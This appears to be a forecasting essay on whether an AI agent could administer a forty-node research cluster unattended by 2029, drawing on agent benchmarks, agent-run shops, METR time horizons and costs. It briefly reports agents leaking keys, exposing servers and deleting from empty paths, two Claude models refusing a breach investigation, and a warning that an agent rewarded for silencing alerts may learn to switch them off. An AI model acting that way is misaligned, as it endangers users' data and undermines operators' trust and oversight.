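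Professional operators set a fairly low standard for security. Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 companies that rent out GPUs. They repeatedly accessed other customers' information using only configuration mistakes and published flaws, some more than three years old. On some clusters, other customers could reach the network for the management controllers. An agent that reliably installed updates and checked for common mistakes would do better than some paid staff.

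### Users with agents of their own

Many of the cluster's users will have agents too. In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) logged activity on Harvard's main research cluster from 7 July to 1 August 2026. Users who ran coding agents made up 19.5% of the 1,611 users but submitted 55.8% of the jobs and used 42.7% of the GPU-hours. Per person, they submitted about five times as many jobs as everyone else and used three times as much GPU time. Some of that gap may exist because heavy users are more likely to adopt agents.

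The pattern of work changed as well as the amount. About a third of the agents' jobs ended within a minute, compared with 9% of jobs that people submitted themselves. Agents cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3% for people, and queried the scheduler 1.7 times as often per job. They also searched whole directory trees nearly eight times as often per user. On the forty-node cluster, two or three such agents could slow the shared storage for everyone without any hardware fault.

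The administrator's agent can respond by limiting how many jobs each user may submit and by sending notifications when jobs end, so that users' agents don't have to keep checking. It also has to watch for new kinds of carelessness. Zheng and colleagues found 127 exposed access keys in about three weeks, and a server that an agent had opened to the public internet without a password. When agents used a command to delete everything under a directory named by a variable, the variable was empty 3.5% of the time, which makes the command start at the top of the file system. An ordinary user's permissions limit the damage, but root access would not.

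Users' agents may also reduce support requests. When a job ran out of memory, agents resubmitted it with the same memory request 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people. But this improvement often didn't last beyond the session. Of the agent users who had failures, 57% had the same failure on at least two occasions, typically about nine hours apart. The administrator's agent could add lessons from these failures to the guidance that every user's agent reads.

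### What the agent has to remember

The administrator's agent has the same problem over a longer period. For the forty-node cluster, the notes it needs one Monday in March might include:

- **A change:** Node 23 has a new memory module and passed its tests on Thursday.
- **A reason:** Node 31 still has the old GPU driver because the chemist's program crashes with the new one. Check again in June.
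- **Unfinished work:** The vendor expects the old module back by the 20th. The storage server's corrected address still needs a restart to confirm it.

Without the second note, the agent in a later run would see that node 31 differs from its neighbours, mistake the difference for drift and change the node to match. Unfinished work is the easiest to lose track of, because a repair that waits ten days for a part may span dozens of separate runs.

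Some faults are visible only in a node's history. Kokolis and colleagues describe "lemon" nodes, which pass their health checks but keep making jobs fail. Meta found 24 of them on the larger of the two clusters by counting each node's repair tickets, removals from the queue and failed jobs over 28 days. Replacing such nodes on both clusters helped reduce failures among large jobs from 14% to 4%. An agent that saw only the current fault would restart a lemon node every few days and record each restart as a success.

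An agent's notes help only if it reads them. In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Stan (2026) describes how Luna, an agent managing a San Francisco shop, wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it for months. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before staff at Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, told Luna to search its memory for the rule. The harness on a cluster should therefore load the list of open work at the start of every run instead of waiting for the agent to look for it.

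The notes must also survive a failure of the agent's own software. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) tested whether 12 agent systems kept the behaviour their users depend on through seven kinds of event on their host platforms. A department could run a smaller version of this test by restarting the agent's machine halfway through a repair and checking whether the agent resumes at the right step.

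### Agents left in charge

Nobody appears to have published a months-long trial of an agent running a cluster, so the best evidence comes from agents doing other jobs. In *AutoVend* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues had agents run 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. The agents ordered stock for a shared warehouse and paid for every visit to a machine, much as a cluster's agent would have to order parts and send for a technician. They started with 40,000 yuan. A program with fixed rules for ordering and pricing finished with 211,000. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 and beat the program in all three of its runs, but the other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000 and never beat it.

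No agent went broke, but in 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly in days 136–165 than in days 16–45. Weather, holidays and stock also differed between the two periods, so the agents' decisions may not explain all of the slowdown. The logs also contain mistakes that would matter on a cluster. One agent tried to hand out more of a product than the warehouse held, corrected itself, and made the same mistake five days later. Another paid to visit the same machine on consecutive days, the second time to add four items.

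*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested continuous operation more directly, but for only 90 minutes at a time. About 60 faults hit an online service during the first hour. The harness started the agent every two minutes with a saved workspace. For each fault, the agent earned a third of a point for linking the fault to the right alerts, another third for also finding the cause, and the last third for then repairing the fault in time. The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100, and a program without a language model came second with 33.5. No agent repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active.

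That result is weak evidence about a small cluster. Sixty faults an hour is more than 4,000 times the rate of 119 a year, and each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes before the benchmark removed it. Tian and colleagues also used cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. With only five faults, one agent's score rose from 25.4 to 38.9, although those runs differed in other ways too. The benchmark is more informative about the hours after a power cut, when many things fail together.

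Real businesses run by agents have had mixed results. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop that Claude ran in the company's offices. The shop lost money at first, but newer models, better tools and required procedures largely eliminated the loss-making weeks. One of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. People still had to stock the shelves and rescue the agent from bad deals.

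A Stockholm café managed by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, did worse. Its funds fell from 300,000 kronor to 18,486 in under three months, according to *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026). Opening costs explain part of the drop, but *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, which an Andon Labs employee blamed on its limited memory of earlier orders. In November, the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and running the model often cost at least as much as the day's sales brought in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). The forgotten orders are more relevant to a cluster than the losses, because a café can fail for reasons unrelated to its manager.

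Work on computers has gone more smoothly. In *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026), an agent ran machine-learning experiments on GPUs for over 30 days. A human gave it an instruction every three to five days, mostly about major changes of direction. The forecast's rules allow such instructions. In the best project, the agent improved its target measure by 52%, with most of the gain in the first 50 of more than 200 experiments. Gains normally slow after the easy improvements have been made, so this isn't evidence that the agent got worse.

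Individual owners also report success, but only anecdotally. *An AI-operated infrastructure control node* describes a Linux server that Claude set up and now runs, and a storage fault that Claude traced to a security label. It gives no figures for failures or uptime. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) gives more detail about failures in a personal agent system that had run since early March. By 11 June, its owner had published 22 incident reports on failures that set off no useful alarm. The owner eventually noticed most of them by reading the system's output. On an unattended cluster, users would have to notice such failures, and they might see only that their results looked odd.

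### When the agent is cut off

The agent depends on the network, its own machine and usually a company that runs the model. In the forty-node layout, the head node is the only route to the private network with the management controllers. If the head node freezes, an agent on a separate machine can't restart it or anything else unless that machine has its own cable to the private network. A mobile data connection would let the agent reach the model when the building's internet is down.

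Long agent runs are more exposed to interruptions in the model provider's service. *EdgeBench* (2026), which runs agents for 12 hours or more, recorded substantially more of these interruptions with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.5, especially after the sixth hour. The cluster keeps running jobs while the model is unavailable. If the provider were down for 1% of the year, about one of the 119 faults would begin during an outage. Losing the model halfway through a repair is more dangerous, so the harness should save each step before carrying it out and leave long operations to ordinary programs that can finish without the model.

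A working model may also refuse to help. When agents from an OpenAI test broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used AI to work out what had happened. According to Nanos and colleagues, two Claude models refused the task and the company turned to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights. An owner should arrange access to a second model from another provider and test it on a simulated break-in.

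If everything fails, a person can still press a power button. The forecast's rules count that as physical work, so a printed page listing the restart order for the machines would be allowed as a backup. If someone had to log in and repair the agent's own machine, that would probably count as a rescue.

### What a year would cost

The running costs of recent agents give a rough idea of what a cluster agent would cost. The first row multiplies the 500 tasks a year assumed earlier for the forty-node cluster by InfraBench's cost per perfect repair for Claude Fable 5. The AutoVend figure, about $240 for 180 days, is GPT-6.1 Sol's gains divided by its gains per dollar.

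| Basis | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 500 tasks at $2.07 each | About $1,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol's daily management in AutoVend | About $500 |
| SRE-Marathon's agents, started every two minutes all year | $500 to $26,000 |
| A full-time administrator at Florida International University's advertised salary | $65,000 to $75,000 |
| A quarter of that post | $16,000 to $19,000 |

The quarter-time post is the fairer comparison for a cluster of this size. The agent is cheaper if it runs only for alerts, messages and scheduled duties. Running an expensive model every two minutes would cost more than employing the person, and simple monitoring programs can watch the cluster for almost nothing.

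The owner would still pay for 60 hours of physical work a year, at 30 visits of two hours each. The owner could also spend some of the savings on a contract with a human administrator for repairs the agent can't finish, though this falls outside the terms of the forecast. If the agent resolved 95% of 119 faults a year, the administrator would get about six calls.

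## Projecting the evidence to 2030

An agent that runs a cluster in 2029 will probably use a model that nobody has built yet. Forecasters extend the trend in earlier models' performance to estimate what such models could do. They most often use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models.

### How METR measures time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task six times. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, P, to the human time, t:

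log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a − b × log₂ t

A more capable model has a higher a, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length t at which the probability of success P is one half. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) gives the latest figures. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, or about three and a half working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

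The 27 hours measure task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. METR counts 1,000 one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Most of an administrator's year consists of short tasks, such as opening accounts, changing limits and repairing nodes, and nearly all of them would take a skilled person much less than 27 hours. Task length is therefore not the main obstacle to running a cluster for a year. The agent has to succeed at short tasks almost every time, and a measure based on succeeding half the time provides little evidence that it can.

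METR's professionals also start each task without background knowledge, as a new hire or contractor would. The horizon therefore compares the agent with a newcomer, and someone who has run the same cluster for five years would often be faster.

### Extending the trend to the end of 2029

If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon at a later date is:

horizon = 27 hours × 2^(months since November 2026 ÷ doubling time in months)

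The table uses METR's latest doubling time and a slower one of seven months, which was METR's first estimate. In January, METR (2026) calculated a similar figure, 196.5 days, for the whole period it had measured.

| Date | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 1 January 2029, the latest start for the unattended year | 3,600 hours | 330 hours |
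| End of 2029 | 36,000 hours | 1,100 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 36,000 hours is 18 years of one person's work, and 1,100 hours is a little over six months. Neither number is a prediction. No one could check whether a model had reached the 18-year horizon, because there is no set of tasks that long with measured human times. Even the current range is hard to measure. In March, METR (2026) noted that none of the roughly 230 tasks in its suite at the time was longer than 30 hours.

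The doubling time has also shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January update, attributes the faster pace to growth in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. The essay predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of computing budgets. No slowdown had appeared by November.

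The pace could also increase if AI speeds up AI research. Another METR study, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). Most of the increase probably came from AI's contribution, and METR found no bottleneck that would stop it growing.

Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper did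 not dispute that growth had been exponential.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the current level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that large would move a forecast date by about four months at the fast pace and eight months at the slow one.

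Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how noisy these measurements are. In January, she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) called her prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The November measurement of 27 hours, which used different tasks, was close to her prediction.

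### From half the time to nearly every time

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way in 2025 to convert a time horizon into other rates of success. Suppose a task consists of many small steps, a mistake at any step ruins the result, and the risk is the same for every minute of human work. The chance of success then halves with each additional horizon's length of work, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life:

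P = 2^(−t ÷ h)

Here h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task. This is called a constant-hazard model. To find the longest task an agent completes at a given rate, rearrange the formula:

t = h × log₂(1 ÷ P)

If h is 27 hours and P is 99%, t is about 23 minutes. The next table applies the same formula to a repair that would take a skilled person two hours.

| Success rate | Longest task at a 27-hour horizon | Horizon needed for a two-hour repair | Date, doubling every 3.6 months | Date, doubling every 7 months |
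|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6 hours | Already reached | Already reached |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 138 hours | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 1,390 hours | August 2028 | March 2030 |

An agent would need a 99.9% success rate on each repair to have a good chance of completing every repair in a year with 119 faults. It would reach that rate well before the end of 2029 at the fast pace and in early 2030 at the slow pace. These dates assume that cluster repairs are as easy for agents as METR's tasks and that the constant-hazard model is right.

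Ord found that the model described METR's early results reasonably well, and its mechanism is plausible because long tasks offer more chances to go wrong. But the model predicts that GPT-5 should have succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 44 minutes, while *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR's figure was 25 minutes. GPT-5 was therefore less dependable on short tasks than its 50% horizon implied.

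METR's choice of curve could explain much of that difference. According to its March note, METR's fit tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% one. Reasonable alternatives cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. Changes that large would be more than enough to make GPT-5's two horizons agree with Ord's formula.

When GPT-5 attempted the same tasks repeatedly, its failures depended much more on the task than on luck, which is harder to reconcile with a constant risk of failure per minute. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute carried the same risk, it would have had at most a 63% chance of success on each attempt, and would have succeeded on all six attempts at fewer than 7% of these tasks.

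An agent running a cluster might reliably restore a frozen node but always misdiagnose a failing disk. Retrying would not correct the diagnosis. However, the owner could discover the problem by planting that fault on a test cluster, and written guidance might then fix it permanently. Random mistakes would be harder to prevent this way, though easier to fix by retrying.

Nguyen and Fithian's result is another reason to doubt the model's predictions for short tasks. The model predicts that cutting a task from 23 minutes to 2.3 minutes would reduce the failure rate from 1% to 0.1%. If tasks of those two lengths are about equally hard for AI, breaking a repair into small pieces would improve reliability much less than the model predicts.

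### Whether reliability keeps up with ability

METR has not published 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend. If so, the 99% horizon would double as often as the 50% horizon but remain a small fraction of its length.

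Data from real work are less favourable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks from its employees without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

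Ord's formula converts these rates into rough horizons. If we take the middle of each range, the results imply a 50% horizon of 1.3 to 1.9 hours in March and 2.5 to 3.7 hours in October. The October figure is about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The horizon nearly doubled in seven months, so its doubling time is about seven and a half months, close to METR's older, slower trend.

Employees may hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. On the other hand, OpenAI's researchers use the company's newest models, and use them heavily. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports use of up to $23,000 a day. A department with forty machines would not pay that much to have them run.

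The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is larger still when agents must succeed 80% of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the models' scores on other benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The OpenAI ratio implies that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

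Those ratios compare OpenAI's and Google's figures with estimates, not with METR's own measurements. Naam also discusses the objections that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the tasks may be impossible, which would lower the success rate of even a reliable agent. But even if Naam's ratios are several times too large, agents are much less dependable at work than their benchmark results suggest.

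For the unattended year, the choice between these measures matters more than the choice of doubling time. Suppose a cluster has 119 faults in a year and a skilled person would need two hours to repair each one. The table shows the constant-hazard model's results for three horizons projected to the start of 2029. The projection in the last row starts from OpenAI's internal results, which give a horizon of about three hours in October 2026.

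| Basis | Horizon at the start of 2029 | Success on a two-hour repair | Failed repairs in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, doubling every 3.6 months | 3,600 hours | 99.96% | 0.05 |
| METR's tasks, doubling every 7 months | 330 hours | 99.6% | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's internal work, doubling every 7.5 months | 35 hours | 96% | 4 or 5 |

Four or five failed repairs could be harmless if each left one compute node switched off, but a single failure could end the trial if it stopped the storage server and somebody had to fix it.

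The success rate of OpenAI's agents also varied by type of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring a run means watching a long job, noticing problems and responding to them, which an agent running a cluster would also have to do. Writing serving code is closer to building new infrastructure, which a small cluster rarely needs. An agent running a small cluster might therefore do better than OpenAI's averages suggest, but one that fails about a fifth of its monitoring tasks still needs a person to supervise it.

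### The case for yes

Tests of this kind of work have soon become easy for the best agents. Within a few months, they went from failing on many of the 17 faults in SREGym-Lite to solving all of them. Several times during 2026, agents succeeded at repairing faults that none could repair at the start of the year. At that pace, they could improve a great deal in three more years, even if the remaining faults are harder.

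However, developers choose benchmarks that software can score, and performance on other work has improved less. In one of METR's newer tests, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best models still improved on that test in a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Deciding what a professor means by "hogging the GPUs" is more like designing an evaluation than fixing a wrong port number.

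The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has also been falling about 13-fold a year, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). At that rate, work that cost $2,400 in October 2026 would cost about $14 two years later, or about $5,000 a year if done daily. A department could then afford to have several agents check every risky command.

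Cheaper checking would catch careless mistakes, but it would help less with gaps in knowledge. For example, five agents could all agree on the wrong diagnosis if none of them reads the disk's health report.

### Training for work that has no automatic test

Dave Beckett, an engineer at the cloud company Crusoe, gives a more fundamental reason for doubt in *A World Model for Operations* (2026). Beckett argues that coding suits reinforcement learning because a computer can compile a program, run its tests and return a pass or fail millions of times at little cost. Operations work has no such test. A change to a live system can look right for weeks, and the first sign that it was wrong is often an incident.

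Records of past incidents would provide realistic training examples, since engineers usually find a cause and a fix eventually. But a well-run service produces perhaps two dozen useful reports a year, far too few to train on. Letting an agent practise on live systems would produce more examples, but it would disrupt service for the people using them.

Beckett's proposed solution is to build a simulated system and break it on purpose. The simulator records the true cause of every fault and the true effect of every action, so it can score the agent exactly. Developers train self-driving cars partly this way. Beckett has not built such a simulator and expects two problems.

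An agent learns whatever the score rewards, so if it earns points for stopping an alert quickly, it may learn to switch the alert off. The simulator also contains only the faults that its builders understood. In Amazon's 2017 storage outage, a mistyped command removed machines, and the failure spread to other subsystems through a connection that nobody had documented. A simulator built beforehand would have lacked that connection, so an agent could have trained in it for years without learning to expect the outage.

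A small cluster is easier to simulate than the services Beckett has in mind. Ten virtual machines can run the real Slurm, configuration tools and storage software, so the builders would not have to imitate them. Many of the faults a department sees, such as expired certificates, full disks and wrong clocks, are well known, and Beckett agrees that simulators could cover faults of this type. But virtual machines are much slower than an abstract simulation, and they do not overheat or develop loose cables.

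Scores on planted faults have also risen very quickly without any published training system like the one Beckett describes. General training in coding and reasoning evidently carries over to some operations work. Nobody has measured how much, because no public study compares an agent's success on simulated faults and on real incidents at the same site.

### Local differences and responsibility for outages

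Every cluster has exceptions that come from its history, such as a node that must keep an old driver or a storage server that staff avoid restarting. An agent trained on typical systems could treat these as errors. Written guidance and saved notes would handle many of them. A new human administrator has to learn them too but can ask a colleague, while under the forecast's rules, people can't diagnose faults for the agent. The owner would have to record the important exceptions before the year begins, including some that people remember only when something breaks.

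Somebody also has to be accountable for an outage. A university can discipline or retrain an administrator who deletes a professor's data, but it cannot do either to an agent. A department head may be unwilling to accept responsibility for an agent with root access to everyone's files.

A company could solve this by selling administration as a service, with an agent doing the work and the company accepting liability in the contract. Departments already buy administration from central offices on similar terms. But the company would probably keep engineers on call to limit its risk, and if they typed commands during the year, the cluster would not count as unattended. The service would still be cheaper and perhaps better. This objection therefore has little bearing on what agents can do, but it makes owners less likely to let them work entirely alone.

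### What administrators expect

IT Brew's *Can AI replace sysadmins?* cites a survey in which 80% of system administrators expected AI or other automation to take over log analysis by 2027. The figures were 67% for deciding which security flaws to fix first and 55% for troubleshooting. An administrator can hand over all three tasks and still approve every repair.

In the same article, Brent Ellis of the research firm Forrester expects one model to find a problem, another to plan the repair and a third to write the script, with a person checking the result. Pat Casey, a co-founder of the software company ServiceNow, says people can hand "10%, 20%" of the work to agents and sees no evidence that the job is disappearing. Casey's estimate is a poor guide to what agents could do in 2029, because it describes products at the time and ServiceNow sells to the IT departments in question.

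Apparently no one has surveyed the owners of small clusters on whether they would give an agent root access and stop assigning a person to the work. The universities' rules for users' agents suggest that most owners would currently refuse. Even Dag, an enthusiast on the Beowulf mailing list, runs every major change by hand.

### Prices and forecasts

The closest prediction-market question, Manifold's on cloud administration by 2030, stood at 78% in February 2026. Traders had bet only about 1,900 units of play money on it, less than two new users together receive for joining, so one confident person could have moved the probability a long way. The question also requires much less than running a cluster, so a trader could reasonably put it at 95% and a year of unattended operation at a small fraction of that.

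Expert forecasts mostly concern AI in general:

| Source and date | Forecast | Bearing on a small cluster |
|---|---|---|
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | A median of three years until AI matches people at most intellectual work | Would make the technical ability available in time |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | On a naive extrapolation, AI could fully automate its own research in less than a year | Would make every trend above too slow |
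| Naam, November 2026 | Real-world ability is far behind the popular projections, and the gap is growing | Favours the slower dates |

The forecasters disagree partly because they rely on different data. Mowshowitz draws on METR's study of Anthropic, and Naam draws on figures from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had METR redact the most informative evidence from the study, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company's models are better at ordinary work too, or mainly at research tasks with clear scores.

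### What each version still requires

The demonstration version requires someone to run the trial. At 119 faults a year, a four-week trial would include about nine. An agent that completes 95% of repairs has a 63% chance of completing all nine, and one that completes 99% has a 91% chance. The agent does not have to complete every repair, because the standard is a competent human administrator. Published tests already cover most parts of the job separately, including vague requests, diagnosis, lasting repairs and recovery from a power cut. No test has yet combined them on one cluster, where a mistake in the first week can cause a fault in the third. The testers would also have to plant faults below the application, such as a failing disk, and let the agent recover from backups that it cannot delete.

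For the unattended-year version, the agent and a willing owner must both be in place by 1 January 2029. By then the agent must complete short repairs well over 95% of the time in real use, and its failures must stay small enough that nobody has to log in. The owner can help a great deal beforehand by arranging separate backups, a second route to the management controllers, a spare model from another provider and a written account of the cluster's oddities. Giving up human approval of irreversible commands for a full year is harder. An owner would have little reason to do so unless somebody paid for the experiment, because approving one command a week takes almost no effort. A research group with its own cluster is the most likely candidate.

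The common-practice version would require one in ten owners to make that choice, and most would want to see it work elsewhere first. If the earliest convincing year-long trial ended in late 2028 or 2029, they would have a year or less to read the results, find a supplier, settle who is liable and reassign their administrator. Each would save perhaps a quarter of one salary. Owners who already share an administrator with other groups would save less, and could get most of the benefit by giving that person an agent.
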